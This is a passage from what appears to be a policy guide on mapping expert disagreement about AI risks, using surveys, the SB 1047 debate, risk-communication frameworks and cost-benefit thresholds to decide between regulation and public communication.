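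Asking the same question twice also gave different answers. One question was about two AI-caused disasters within three years, the second much worse than the first. In the ten-minute version, the concerned participants' median estimate of existential catastrophe after such disasters was 37%. In the hour-long version it was 17%, below their initial 25%. Perhaps, given more time, people considered how governments would react. But the longer version also included clarifications, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of wording.

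The best-known *framing effect* in AI surveys, a change in answers caused by how the question is worded, comes from Grace and colleagues. In their 2023 survey, AI researchers collectively gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. They gave the same chance that machines could do every occupation by 2116. Occupations consist largely of tasks, so a 69-year difference is very large for a change in wording.

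Definitions can have a similar effect on a single person. One sceptic raised their estimate from 0.1% to 0.3%, partly because they noticed that a disaster would still count if final extinction came long after 2100. They then lowered it to 0.2%, partly because they worked out that an economy below $1 trillion would mean at least 85% of people were dead. Another sceptic's first figure was wrong by a factor of ten because of a typing error. Each entry should therefore include the exact question and its date, and it is safer to write very small probabilities both as percentages and in a form like "1 in a million". If the choice of response matters a lot, the ministry can ask the question in two ways and record both answers. If the answers differ widely, it shouldn't base the choice on either number alone.

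### What kind of disagreement is it?

Few governments can hire 22 people for two months for each scenario. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) tried to get some of the same information from public statements. They extracted 1,943 conclusions about AI's risks and effects from nearly every episode of the Lex Fridman podcast, a series of long interviews, released between April 2018 and March 2026.

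Language models did most of the work. Two models separately broke each argument into premises, and a third compared their results and produced the final version. The models sorted the premises into five types:

- facts about the present or past
- forecasts
- claims about causes
- definitions
- judgements of value

They also labelled each conclusion optimistic, pessimistic or neutral on each topic it covered. For three topics, the models then paired every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one from a different speaker. They looked for the points on which each pair clashed, and kept as *roots* the clashes that didn't depend on any other.

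On existential risk, claims about causes made up 40% of the roots and forecasts 26%. On jobs, forecasts made up 48% and causes 38%. Facts were a much smaller source of conflict than their share of the arguments would suggest. On jobs, for example, they made up over a third of the premises but under 8% of the roots. On human relationships, speakers also argued about what a good relationship is and whether one with an AI can count. Values and definitions seemed to matter more there than on the other topics, but the sample was small and the difference could be due to chance.

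For example, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy disagree about whether advanced AI can be controlled. LeCun thinks that catastrophic AI risks are manageable, while Yampolskiy thinks that permanent control of superintelligent AI is impossible. The models traced their dispute to three questions: whether powerful AI will arrive gradually enough for safeguards to keep up, whether well-behaved AI systems could stop rogue ones, and whether the history of countermeasures is any guide when a first mistake could be fatal. These could go directly into the evidence row as candidate cruxes, though someone would have to make them more precise.

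The type of disagreement also affects what the ministry should do next. If the two sides disagree about a forecast, it can wait for evidence, and if they disagree about a cause, it can fund research. If they are using a word differently, it can ask them to agree on a definition. A disagreement over values, such as the one about delays for honest customers, needs a political decision.

Another finding is that opposing quotations often don't contradict each other. On existential risk, 82% of the opposed pairs were contradictory, compared with 37% on jobs and only 26% on relationships. In the remaining pairs, one person could consistently have held both views. For example, "AI companions help some lonely people" is optimistic and "AI companions weaken some marriages" is pessimistic, but both may be true. Before recording a disagreement, the mapper should check that the two claims can't both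 be true.

This study has weaknesses that matter for a government. The guests on one technology podcast aren't a representative sample of experts, and they are even less representative of the people a law would affect. The speakers also left a lot unsaid. By the models' count, this included over 40% of their value judgements, which the models had to infer. Two doctoral students accepted 196 of 200 extracted arguments without reservation, but they didn't check the later sorting of disagreements. Koçak and colleagues draw support from the adversarial collaboration, which also found that people were divided more by forecasts and ideas about how AI works than by moral values.

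### Recording agreement

A map also needs to record what both sides accept, since that is often where a government can act first. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) lists eleven points on which people from two opposing teams agree. *AI 2027* is a scenario in which AI transforms the world within a few years, after it takes over AI research. *AI as Normal Technology* is an essay arguing that AI will spread gradually, as electricity and the internet did. At a workshop in July 2025, people from both teams spent two days looking for strongly held disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. They published the list that November.

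Three of the points, rearranged as map entries, look like this:

| Issue | Both sides accept | They disagree about | Measures both accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Nobody has solved it, and tests often miss the failures | Whether other controls would still work on AI as able as top humans | Alignment research; controls that work without it; no AI control of critical systems |
| Automated AI research | Rapid progress in secret would be dangerous | Whether it would lead to runaway progress or run into real-world limits | Fast public reporting of capability trends, test results and safety incidents |
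| AI in the economy | Its spread is generally good | How long it would stay gradual | Government help with adoption, including for defence against cyberattacks |

Both sides accept some measures that would be useful whichever side is right about the disputed question. Reporting gives governments some warning if AI research speeds up dramatically, and it teaches outsiders more about widely used products even if research doesn't speed up. The two sides also agreed that developers should have to disclose their safety measures and that independent auditors should examine their systems.

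The opposing positions are recorded separately because averaging them would produce a date that neither side believes and lose the reasons for both. *AI 2027*'s three authors had median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything people can, at least as well. The other side expected people to keep outperforming AI at many jobs for at least 50 years. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* has a section on why a middle ground between the two views is hard to find.

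Agreement doesn't prove that a claim is right, either. All five signatories thought that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently, which already looks wrong after AI's mathematical results in 2026. They also agreed more on general aims than on details. "Auditors should regularly evaluate AI systems" leaves open who pays, what counts as failure and what happens then, and bills often stall on those points. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) looks for agreement at a still more general level. It argues that to benefit from AI, humanity needs a way of living with it that leaves people with real agency, and enough stability between rival powers to build that. Few people would object, but the claim is too general for a ministry to draft a rule from it.

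### Are there only two sides?

*AI as Normal Technology* would usually count as the optimistic side in that exchange, yet it treats alignment as unsolved and calls for mandatory disclosure. People use "optimist" both for someone who expects AI to become very capable and for someone who expects it to turn out well, and people often hold one of these views without the other. In the adversarial collaboration, the median probability that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at over 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work was 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned. The two groups still disagreed greatly about catastrophe.

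The label "normal technology" can mislead in the same way. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites an interview in which Narayanan seems to describe company bosses handing most big decisions to AI. Someone who expects that isn't sceptical of AI's capabilities. A scenario map can avoid this confusion by recording positions on capability and harm in separate rows.

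Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) take the objection further in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*. They argue that people's views don't fit the popular picture of two camps, one worried about present harms such as discrimination and the other about losing control of future AI. The camps overlap, disagree internally and leave out many others, such as open-source developers, security professionals and most of the world outside the rich countries. They list nine basic issues on which people differ, from whether AI will soon do most economically useful tasks to whether its makers have too much power. Even with only two possible answers to each, there are 2⁹ = 512 possible combinations of views.

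Dividing people into two camps causes practical problems. Someone who thinks the industry exaggerates what AI can do may still want strict rules on its use in hiring. If a map lists that person as an "optimist", a government will expect opposition from someone who could have supported it. Bristow and colleagues also worry that people who keep hearing about two camps will start to behave like members of one, which would make AI policy more partisan.

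The adversarial collaboration ran into the same problem. Its organisers admitted that they were measuring many sets of views rather than two. At the end, the most worried sceptic's estimate was 2% and the least worried concerned participant's was 2.4%, which put them far closer to each other than to most of their own groups.

A two-sided entry is still useful, because a person can be on different sides in different entries. Koçak and colleagues found mixed positions even within single statements. For example, the roboticist Sergey Levine said that today's risks come more from unreliable systems and human misuse than from AI being too capable. The models coded his statement as optimistic about existential risk and pessimistic about reliability. Of the 1,047 conclusions that covered several topics, 174 had mixed labels.

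For the scam messages, two columns are probably enough, because the main question is whether banks will keep up. A third column is worth adding when a group would choose a different measure for a different reason. Suppose a consumer group says that banks could stop most fraud today but don't, because customers bear the losses. It would reject both the campaign and the hold, and ask for a law that makes banks refund victims. That position isn't a compromise between the other two, and without its own column the refund law might never be considered.

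### When one side has a weak case

Listing opposing positions in two equal columns can suggest that they are equally well supported, which journalists call *false balance*. For example, some news coverage set one climate scientist against one person who denied that humans were warming the planet, which made a lopsided question look evenly split. An AI map could do the same by giving equal space to the claim that AI can't write a convincing scam message. Somebody will defend that claim, but it is about what AI can do now, so anyone can test it in an afternoon.

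Mappers can record how many people hold each position, but the count depends on whom they ask. The adversarial collaboration had eleven people on each side because the organisers chose that number. In the podcast study, the count of speakers behind each argument partly reflects whom the host invited. A minority can also be right, especially about a technology that has surprised most experts before.

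It is safer to judge the reasons one at a time. The mapper can mark whether each rests on measurements, on a comparison with another technology or on theory alone, and say who disputes it. If a position's central factual claim has been refuted, the mapper moves the position to a list of rejected views, with the evidence against it. The mapper shouldn't reject a position merely because it rests on theory. On loss of control over AI, both sides rely heavily on theory and disagree, among other things, about how much to trust it.

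### The policy Delphi

A *policy Delphi* can produce more than two positions and test them before they go into the map. Murray Turoff, an American researcher, designed the method around 1970 to draw out the strongest opposing views on a question and the reasons for them, whereas an ordinary Delphi study usually tries to bring experts closer to agreement. The organisers of a policy Delphi don't need the panel to agree, because someone else makes the decision.

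The ministry might recruit 20 people, including bank staff, fraud investigators, AI researchers and scam victims. In the first round, they write down what they expect and which measures they would consider, without seeing each other's names. The ministry's staff merge duplicates and add any serious option that nobody mentioned. In the second round, the panel rates each measure for desirability and feasibility, and each argument for importance and how far they trust it. The spread of ratings matters more here than the average. If half the panel rates the payment hold very desirable and half very undesirable, the average is "neutral", which nobody chose, so the staff ask people at both ends to explain their ratings. In the last round, everyone reads those explanations and rates the items again.

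The separate ratings help show where the panel disagrees. If the panel finds the refund law desirable but not feasible, the ministry needs to talk to the banks or parliament, and more argument about how dangerous scams are won't help. Anonymity is also useful, because the participants in the adversarial collaboration cared a lot about what their peers thought. A panellist from a bank can admit that the bank's checks are poor without saying so in front of colleagues.

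The method takes weeks and depends heavily on the staff, who choose the panel, merge the answers and word the questions. Their framing can also distort the results. They can reduce this risk by showing each panellist the merged version of their argument and asking whether they still recognise it.

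## What makes a risk a matter for regulation, for communication, or for both?

A completed entry lists the measures each side would accept, but the ministry still has to judge whether each is the right kind of measure for the harm, and how likely the harm must be to justify it.

### Who can prevent the harm?

People can avoid some harms as soon as they know about them. A customer who learns to ring back before sending money can start the same day and gets most of the benefit. Information suits such harms, and it leaves people free to ignore the advice if they think the risk is worth taking.

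Rules suit harms that fall on someone other than the person who causes them. If customers bear the losses from fraud, a bank can save money by cutting security checks without covering the losses that result. Economists call such a cost an *externality*. The bank probably knows about the harm already, so telling it again won't change much, but a law that makes it refund victims gives it a reason to check payments properly.

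Rules also help when people want to act but can't act alone. Every bank might be willing to hold large first payments for a day, but the first bank to try it annoys its customers and loses some to a faster competitor, so each bank waits for the others. A rule that binds all of them solves this. AI developers can get stuck in the same way if each would like to test a new model for longer but expects its rivals to release theirs first.

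Many risks call for both regulation and communication. Job applicants can't avoid a biased hiring program if they don't know that the employer uses one. A law could make employers tell them, but an applicant who needs the job may have to accept the program anyway. No public message would stop someone from making an AI-designed virus, but advice about symptoms could slow its spread.

*Rules for Robots*, a framework from the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), sets out how American regulators should decide whether to step in. It draws on a 1993 executive order and 2003 official guidance. Officials demonstrate that a problem exists, define the outcome they want, list the possible solutions and rank them. Demonstrating a problem means finding a *market failure*, in which an obstacle such as missing information or the difficulty of acting together stops people from getting what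 they would willingly pay for. CEI wants evidence that the failure is substantial and usually systemic, and doesn't accept a few striking examples as proof. It also warns against "Ready! Fire! Aim!" rule-making, a phrase from William Reilly, a former head of the US Environmental Protection Agency.

That advice works well for scams, because banks can count them, but it is much harder to follow for a catastrophe that has never happened. CEI concedes that existential risks may need special, more aggressive measures.

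Some rules, such as licences and tests before release, are meant to prevent harm, while others, such as incident reports and orders to take content down, respond to it. Liability does some of both, since it compensates victims and gives companies a reason to be careful. LawAI's *Mapping AI Policy*, a guide for lawmakers, suggests that prevention is worth more when a harm is hard to reverse or happens too fast for anyone to respond. Developers pay for prevention at first, but they usually pass the cost on to their customers. If the law only responds to harm, victims bear it and then have to pursue compensation, which few people would do over a stolen $300.

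### Four aims of communication

Governments talk to the public for at least four reasons, and whoever marks an entry "communication" should specify which one they mean. The ministry could *warn* people that scam messages no longer contain spelling mistakes. It could *instruct* them to ring back on a number they already have. It could *reassure* people who have become too frightened to bank online, or it could *build support* for the payment hold.

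An instruction is useful only if the audience can follow it. Reassurance is honest only if the risk is small, and it does harm if the ministry is wrong. Building support for regulation makes most sense for harms that individuals can't avoid. For example, a voter can't stop a laboratory from making a dangerous virus but can back a party that would regulate laboratories.

One message may have two of these aims. Peter Sandman, a risk communication consultant who started out helping environmental groups alarm people about factory emissions and other dangers, describes the goal as getting people to take precautions or to demand them. A ministry should decide in advance which it wants, because a campaign for a law can succeed without changing anyone's behaviour. If the ministry uses public money to campaign for its own bill, people may also come to distrust its safety advice. Finding out whether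 messages achieve any of these aims requires evidence from trials.

### Hazard and outrage

Sandman (2003), in a short column for workplace safety specialists, sorts communication by two features of a risk. *Hazard* is its probability multiplied by its magnitude. *Outrage* is how upset people are about it, which depends on things like whether they chose the risk, whether they can control it and whether they trust the people responsible. In Sandman's view, knowing that a risk is dangerous tells you almost nothing about whether people find it upsetting. Each combination of the two calls for a different approach:

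- **High hazard, low outrage.** The audience isn't interested, so the message has to be short and striking, and it usually needs the mass media. Sandman originally called this "public relations" and later renamed it "precaution advocacy".
- **Low hazard, high outrage.** In "outrage management", officials spend most of their time listening. They acknowledge complaints, apologise and share control.
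- **High hazard, high outrage.** "Crisis communication" helps people bear their fear. Officials give them something to do, admit uncertainty and avoid too much reassurance.
- **Moderate hazard, moderate outrage.** People are attentive but calm enough to discuss technical details. AIHA's *Fending Off Outrage* (2018), an article Sandman wrote later, calls this the "sweet spot".

The ministry can use the chart right away for scam messages. Both sides expect many of them, and most people don't get upset about a fraud that hasn't happened to them, so the ministry should warn the public.

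Loss of control over AI is much harder to place. If the public is alarmed, an optimist will think the hazard is low and want to calm people down, while a pessimist will think it is high and want to help them face it. Neither can use the chart to persuade the other, because they disagree about the hazard level, which is one of its axes. In a guide for officials, Sandman openly assumes that the reader already considers the public's concern technically unjustified. An official who makes that assumption about a disputed AI risk has sided with the optimist before looking at the evidence.

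The chart covers only communication, so the ministry can't use it to decide on the payment hold. But outrage can be a sign that a rule is missing. If customers are furious because they lost money their bank could have protected, a refund law may help them more than an apology.

### Three strategies for six kinds of risk

*A New Approach to Risk Evaluation and Management* (Klinke and Renn, 2002) offers a broader scheme that includes regulation. If people know the probability and the damage reasonably well, officials should use a *risk-based* strategy, ranking risks by severity and reducing the worst. If people know too little to rank risks sensibly, officials should use a *precaution-based* strategy, for example by limiting an activity in time and space so that they can stop it if something goes wrong. If people disagree about values, or about how much a danger matters, officials should use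 a *discourse-based* strategy and involve those people in the decision. *Precautionary Approach*, a later restatement, gives numerical safety limits as an example of the risk-based strategy and keeping exposure "as low as reasonably achievable" as an example of precaution.

Klinke and Renn describe six classes of risk, each named after a figure from Greek mythology:

| Class | What it is like | Example | Strategy |
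|---|---|---|---|
| Damocles | Enormous damage, known to be unlikely | Nuclear power stations | Risk-based |
| Cyclops | Damage known, probability unknown | Earthquakes | Risk-based |
| Pythia | Damage and probability both unknown | Some uses of genetic engineering | Precaution-based |
| Pandora | Widespread, lasting and hard to reverse | Persistent pollutants | Precaution-based |
| Cassandra | Likely and serious, but so delayed that people ignore it | Climate change | Discourse-based |
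| Medusa | Small according to experts, but frightening to the public | Electromagnetic fields | Discourse-based |

An AI-designed virus might belong in the Cyclops class, since past pandemics give some idea of the damage but nobody knows how likely AI is to cause one. Someone unsure of both the likelihood and the damage of loss of control would class it as Pythia, while a confident optimist would class it as Medusa. As with Sandman's chart, people must already agree on much about a risk before they can agree on its class.

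The distinction behind the classes can be more useful to a mapper than the classes themselves. Klinke and Renn separate *uncertainty*, where the facts are unclear, from *ambiguity*, where people dispute what is desirable or how serious a harm is. It is uncertain whether bank checks will keep up with scams. How long honest customers should have to wait for their payments is ambiguous, so the ministry should ask customers about it and be prepared to change its plans. An advertising campaign would not count as discourse, because the people who see it have no say in the decision.

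Precaution is hard to apply because many risks are uncertain, and uncertainty alone gives officials no reason to deal with one before another. Klinke and Renn suggest looking at how far the harm would spread, how long it would last and whether anyone could undo it. By these tests, releasing a powerful AI model for anyone to download deserves more caution than offering it through a website, because the developer can shut down the website but can't recall downloaded copies. *Systemic Risks as Challenge for Policy Making in Risk Governance* (Klinke and Renn, 2006) applies this approach to risks whose effects spread well beyond the original area of harm. Scams could become such a risk if people stopped believing real messages from banks, hospitals and courts.

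### One think tank's sort of 28 concerns

*Picking the Right Policy Solutions for AI Concerns* (2024) is a more recent attempt that applies directly to AI. It gives each of 28 concerns one of five responses. Its publisher, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), is an American think tank that favours rapid adoption of new technology and generally opposes rules it thinks would slow innovation.

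| ITIF's response | Concerns | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation specific to AI | 4 | Fraud; harmful automated decisions |
| General regulation | 6 | Easier bioweapons; election deepfakes |
| Nonregulatory policy specific to AI | 8 | Superintelligence; discrimination |
| General nonregulatory policy | 5 | Displaced office workers |
| No new policy | 5 | Mass unemployment; unhealthy attachment to AI companions |

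Most of the 13 nonregulatory entries call for measures such as research funding, technical standards or help for workers rather than communication, and government spending counts as a policy response. Only one entry, on manipulation of voters, has public education as its main remedy.

ITIF gives reasons for each choice, so readers can see where they disagree. It argues that a chatbot gives little help in making bioweapons, because the information is already available and the laboratory work is the hard part. It therefore wants laboratories that rent out equipment for remote use to check their customers and experiments, whether or not the customers use AI. It calls the danger from superintelligence hypothetical and currently unprovable, like that from hostile aliens, and proposes an institute to work out how people would recognise such a system.

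Several American states have since chosen regulation for some of the same concerns. ITIF thought existing civil rights law was enough to address discrimination, but Colorado passed a law requiring developers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent it. ITIF also wanted no new policy on AI companions because there was little research on who used them. But LawAI reports that states have begun to legislate on psychological harms, after lawsuits alleging that chatbots contributed to teenage suicides. In 2025, California and New York also passed laws requiring the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

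ITIF's entry on mass unemployment has a more basic problem, which is that it gives one answer for the whole concern. It notes that Korinek told the US Senate there was about a 10% chance of AGI in the near future, which would make human work much less valuable. It replies that AGI is speculative and that no policy is needed. But a 10% chance might be too low to justify rebuilding the tax system and still high enough to justify a contingency plan, and readers can't tell which of these measures ITIF was rejecting.

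### How likely does a harm have to be?

Standard cost–benefit reasoning can produce a rule that takes the measure into account. The version here is only an illustration, and none of the schemes above uses it. Let *p* be the probability of the harm, *L* the loss if it happens, *r* the share of that loss that a measure would avert, and *c* the cost of the measure. Without the measure, the expected loss is pL. With it, the expected loss is p(1 − r)L, plus the cost. The measure is worthwhile if

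p(1 − r)L + c < pL

which simplifies to

p > c/(rL)

The right-hand side is the *action threshold*, the probability of harm above which the measure is worth its cost.

Suppose the loss would be 100, in any unit, and a law that costs 1.5 in the same unit would avert 30% of it. The law is worth passing if the probability of the loss is above 1.5/(0.3 × 100) = 5%. An optimist who puts the probability at 1% should oppose the law, and a pessimist at 20% should support it. If a simpler law averted the same share for 0.15, the threshold would be 0.5% and both should support it, even though they would still disagree as much about the danger.

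The choices in the scam entry follow from the same calculation, with extra losses that would be $500 million a year. The costs and effects below are also imaginary, and the cost of the hold is net of its savings on ordinary fraud.

| | Ring-back campaign | One-day payment hold |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per year | $4 million | $50 million |
| Share of extra losses averted | 10% | 30% |
| Action threshold | 8% | 33% |
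| Optimist, at 20% | Accepts | Rejects |
| Pessimist, at 60% | Accepts | Accepts |

The two sides disagree about how long the losses will last, but this doesn't change the threshold, because each extra year adds a year of costs as well as a year of losses.

The ministry can also see that the evidence about banks is worth waiting for, because it would lead both sides to agree on whether to use the hold, even though they would still disagree about the danger. If banks stop a smaller share of fraud over the next year, both estimates rise to at least 60%, well above the 33% threshold, and both sides want the hold. If they don't, both estimates fall to 25% or less, and neither side wants it.

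The sort therefore applies to pairs of risks and measures. Nobody can say whether scam messages call for regulation until someone names the regulation, what it costs and what it would achieve. For each pair, the ministry can compare both sides' estimates with the threshold:

- If both estimates are above it, adopt the measure.
- If both are below it, leave the measure alone.
- If only one is above it, look for evidence on the crux or for a cheaper measure. If neither is available, the choice is political.

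The scenario then goes under policy, communication, both or neither, depending on which measures passed. The ministry should recalculate after adopting one, because measures overlap. If the campaign has already averted 10% of the extra losses, the hold can reduce only the remaining $450 million a year, so the hold's threshold rises from 33% to 37%.

### When the sides disagree about more than probability

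So far, both sides have assumed the same loss, cost and effect, but real opponents seldom do. The optimist thinks the law that costs 0.15 would avert 30% of the loss and supports it. The pessimist may think that such a weak law would avert only 0.5%, which gives a threshold of 0.15/(0.005 × 100) = 30%. The pessimist puts the danger at 20%, below that threshold, and so opposes the law, despite thinking the danger twenty times as likely as the optimist does. A mapper who looked only at the probabilities would wrongly expect the pessimist to support the law and the optimist to oppose it.

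Measures can also create new risks. If the law that costs 1.5 also added a 1% chance of a separate loss of 100, perhaps by leaving a few companies with too much power, its expected cost would be 2.5 and its threshold would rise from 5% to 8.3%.

The argument over SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, involved most of these disagreements. The bill would have made developers of the most expensive AI models take precautions against catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it after intense lobbying, and *California's AI Act Vetoed* reports that he said the bill had "created its own weather system". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Guide to SB 1047*, considered transparency the bill's main addition to existing law. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who opposed the bill, thought it would make open release of the most advanced models difficult or impossible.

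The two sides argued about the cost of compliance on Astral Codex Ten, the blog of the psychiatrist Scott Alexander. Alexander guessed that a company like OpenAI would need one or two extra employees to comply. One reader replied that a similar law a year earlier would have prevented many competing models from appearing. Another pointed out that computing gets cheaper, so a rule aimed at four giant companies could eventually apply to small ones.

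They also differed on the size of the loss. The bill treated a cyberattack causing $500 million of damage as a critical harm, and a critic said that ordinary attacks had already caused more damage. Alexander agreed that one such attack wouldn't be terrible, but pointed out that someone could ask the same AI to carry out a second. L should include repetitions if a harm is easy to repeat.

One of the blog's readers brought up the *Learned Hand formula*, named after an American judge. It treats people as negligent if they skip a precaution that costs less than the probability of an accident multiplied by the loss it would cause. The reader valued the world economy at $100 trillion and calculated that a 10% chance of losing it would justify any precaution costing up to $10 trillion. That figure assumes the precaution removes the whole risk, and one that removed a thousandth of it would be worth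 at most $10 billion.

When the loss is so large, a small change in a measure's estimated effect can reverse the rule's result. With the same $100 trillion, a measure that costs $1 billion and averts 1% of the loss has a threshold of 0.1%. The typical sceptic in the adversarial collaboration, whose estimate is 0.12%, should accept it, as should the typical concerned participant. But if the measure averted 0.8% of the loss, the threshold would be 0.125% and the typical sceptic should refuse. Nobody can estimate the effect of an AI law that precisely. If extinction is treated as an infinite loss, the rule can't help anyone choose between precautions, because every precaution with any effect passes, whatever it costs.

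### Acting early or waiting for evidence

The rule also leaves out timing. One critic of SB 1047 objected that there were no examples of the harms it was meant to prevent. Alexander compared this to opposing nuclear safety because no nuclear plant had ever melted down. Alexander thought it useful to prevent harms before they arose, especially if AI might help someone build a nuclear weapon.

In *SB 1047 is Amended*, Ball argued that policy should respond to known facts, not guesses about a technology with an uncertain future. Ball wrote that the computer industry would have turned out worse if a 1984 law had made manufacturers responsible for any major harm people did with their computers. Ball accepted that if AI really were very dangerous, a bill like SB 1047 would be among the lightest ways to deal with it, and promised to reconsider if new evidence appeared. But Ball held that the bill's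 supporters had to meet a high burden of proof because it attacked the freedom to release software without permission.

Second Thoughts' *What Are the Real Questions in AI?* compares these two arguments and points out that Ball's assumes clear evidence will arrive while there is still time to act. A small extension of the rule shows how much depends on this assumption. For someone who puts the probability of harm at 10%, the law that costs 1.5 and averts 30% of a loss of 100 has an expected gain of 0.1 × 30 − 1.5 = 1.5 if passed now. If they wait, they pay for the law only if the danger proves real, so the expected gain is 0.1 × (30 − 1.5) = 2.85, provided the evidence comes in time. If there is a chance *q* that it comes too late, the expected gain from waiting falls to 2.85 × (1 − *q*).

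Waiting is better for this person if q is below about 47%. For someone who puts the probability of harm at 20%, q has to be below about 21%. With the cheaper law, which costs 0.15, q has to be below 2% because waiting saves so little money. The calculation assumes the evidence will settle the question completely, which makes waiting look better than it usually is.

In the scam case, q is low because losses show up every month and the banks could introduce a payment hold within weeks. An AI-designed virus, however, might give no usable warning. Ball and Alexander could therefore both be right about different risks.

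Alexander's readers tested the nuclear comparison. One noted that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission was founded 14 years after a reactor explosion killed three people, which suggests that governments do wait. Another replied that the older Atomic Energy Commission had regulated reactor safety since 1954, though not very well. A third cited the Windscale weapons plant in Britain, where an engineer insisted on chimney filters that others considered a waste of money. The reactor later caught fire, and the filters made the accident much less serious. The most useful reply for a mapper was that early safety work might concentrate on uranium and overlook the water valve that eventually fails. In the rule's terms, a measure designed before anyone has seen the harm may have a low r.

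Early laws can also be hard to change. Another reader gave the example of American financial reporting rules, which have used a $10,000 threshold since 1970. Adjusted for inflation, it would be about $80,000. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026) argues from history that SB 1047 had flaws common to early attempts at regulating new technologies, and that such laws succeed only if they include technical expertise, central oversight and a way to adapt. That is advice about how to write an early law, and it doesn't settle whether to have one. An expiry date is one simple way to force a legislature to review a law. It would only partly address a warning from Ball and the economist Tyler Cowen, reported in *Guide to SB 1047*, that new regulators would look for more things to regulate.

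Ball's position doesn't depend on expecting little from AI. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Ball put the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at 80% or more, while considering it unlikely that a model would turn against humanity. Ball's concern was that a premature law could lock in a bad outcome. For example, openly available models might help to prevent a few AI companies from becoming too powerful, so a law that ended open release could make that danger worse. In a passage quoted by Wiblin, Ball adds that democratic government is meant to be reactive, with the public moving first and the government responding. (Ball has since taken a job at OpenAI, where, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, the work includes shaping the company's policy on advanced AI. The arguments against SB 1047 came two years earlier.)

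People can also keep raising the standard of proof. One of Alexander's readers predicted that after any warning, people who had asked for evidence would say that AI hadn't wiped out a country yet. Both sides can guard against this by filling in their evidence rows on the map before anything happens.

Both sides of this dispute liked one measure, transparency about safety plans. On a Lawfare podcast, Ball called it a good idea for the industry. Transparency is a light burden compared with a licence or a ban, so the threshold for requiring it is low. It should also appeal to people who want to wait, because they need the evidence to arrive early, and requiring developers to report incidents makes that more likely.

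## How do experts and the public rate the same AI scenarios?

The optimists and pessimists on a scenario map are mostly people who follow AI closely, so the ministry has to find out what everyone else believes before it warns or reassures them. A *perception gap* is the difference between how experts and the public rate the same scenario, and it is the usual reason for choosing communication. If experts think a danger is serious and the public has hardly noticed it, a warning seems the obvious response. If the public fears something that experts consider unlikely, officials are tempted to reassure people. If there is no gap, a campaign may only tell people what they already think.

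### What people expect and what they want

In *What does the public think about artificial intelligence?*, Brauner, Hick and colleagues (2023) asked 122 people in Germany to rate 38 short statements, such as "AI will promote innovation", by how likely each was and how good or bad it would be. The researchers converted the answers to a scale from −100 (very unlikely or very bad) to +100 (very likely or very good). They plotted each statement's average ratings on a chart called a *criticality map*, where likelihood increases from left to right and value from bottom to top.

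| Region | Number of statements | Example | Likelihood | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper right: likely and good | 5 | AI promotes innovation | +49 | +50 |
| Upper left: unlikely and good | 5 | More leisure time for everyone | −19 | +22 |
| Lower right: likely and bad | 13 | AI can be hacked | +61 | −79 |
| Lower left: unlikely and bad | 15 | AI leads to the downfall of society | −46 | −63 |

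The researchers thought three groups of developments deserved special attention: those in the lower half of the map, which people don't want; those in the upper left, which people want but don't expect; and those far from the diagonal that runs from lower left to upper right, where expectations and wishes diverge. Hacking was furthest from the diagonal, with a difference of 140 points between its two ratings.

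According to Brauner, Hick and colleagues, such mismatches can make people less willing to accept AI. Information and public debate might reduce them, or governments could respond with rules. The article doesn't explain how to choose between these approaches, so the ministry can use the chart to list candidates but not to decide how to respond to each.

Distance from the diagonal is also a poor measure of danger. The downfall of society is only 17 points off the diagonal, because people find it both terrible and unlikely. Using that distance makes sense in a study of public acceptance, but even a small chance of a terrible outcome can justify a cheap precaution, so anyone mapping risks should look at the whole lower half of the plot.

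The sample was small and far from representative. The researchers recruited people by email, messaging services and social networks. Two-thirds of the participants were women, and the average age of all participants was 34. A few ratings are also puzzling. Participants gave "AI will act responsibly" a value of −42, perhaps because some of them imagined AI taking over responsibilities that belong to people. The statements were so short that it is hard to know how participants interpreted them.

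### Adding the experts

*Misalignments in AI Perception* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) compared how 1,110 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts, mostly from Germany and the Netherlands, rated the same 71 scenarios for the next ten years. Both groups rated likelihood, personal risk, benefit and overall value. *Charting the AI perception gap* (2026) is the peer-reviewed version, but the 2024 preprint has a full table of ratings, on a scale from −100 to +100.

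On average across all the scenarios, experts rated likelihood (25 vs. 13) and benefit (15 vs. −5) higher than the public did, and risk lower (19 vs. 35). The ratings for individual scenarios are more useful for mapping. Each cell below shows the experts' average first, then the public's.

| In ten years, AI… | Likelihood | Personal risk | Benefit | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is misused by criminals | 91 / 68 | 78 / 68 | −62 / −27 | −92 / −66 |
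| can no longer be controlled by humans | −24 / 18 | 44 / 57 | −33 / −24 | −51 / −46 |
| prefers certain groups of people | 67 / 13 | 62 / 38 | −48 / −21 | −59 / −33 |
| destroys many jobs | 57 / 46 | 46 / 49 | 13 / −14 | 3 / −34 |
| decides on medical treatments | 47 / 30 | 13 / 46 | 55 / 6 | 39 / −15 |

Both groups gave criminal misuse the worst value rating of the 71 scenarios. Experts also rated it the most likely, and the public rated it second most likely, just behind self-driving cars. The ministry's campaign therefore doesn't need to spend money warning people that criminals will use AI, and can go straight to the advice about ringing back.

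Experts and the public agree about how bad loss of control would be but disagree about whether it will happen. They rate AI destroying many jobs as similarly likely and similarly risky, but the public thinks it would be bad, while experts are close to neutral. A leaflet explaining how AI works is unlikely to narrow this difference, because the public already expects much the same thing as the experts.

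Experts rate AI that favours certain groups as both more likely and worse than the public does, which makes it the clearest case for warning the public. But a warning would do little to help job applicants, who usually can't avoid a biased hiring program.

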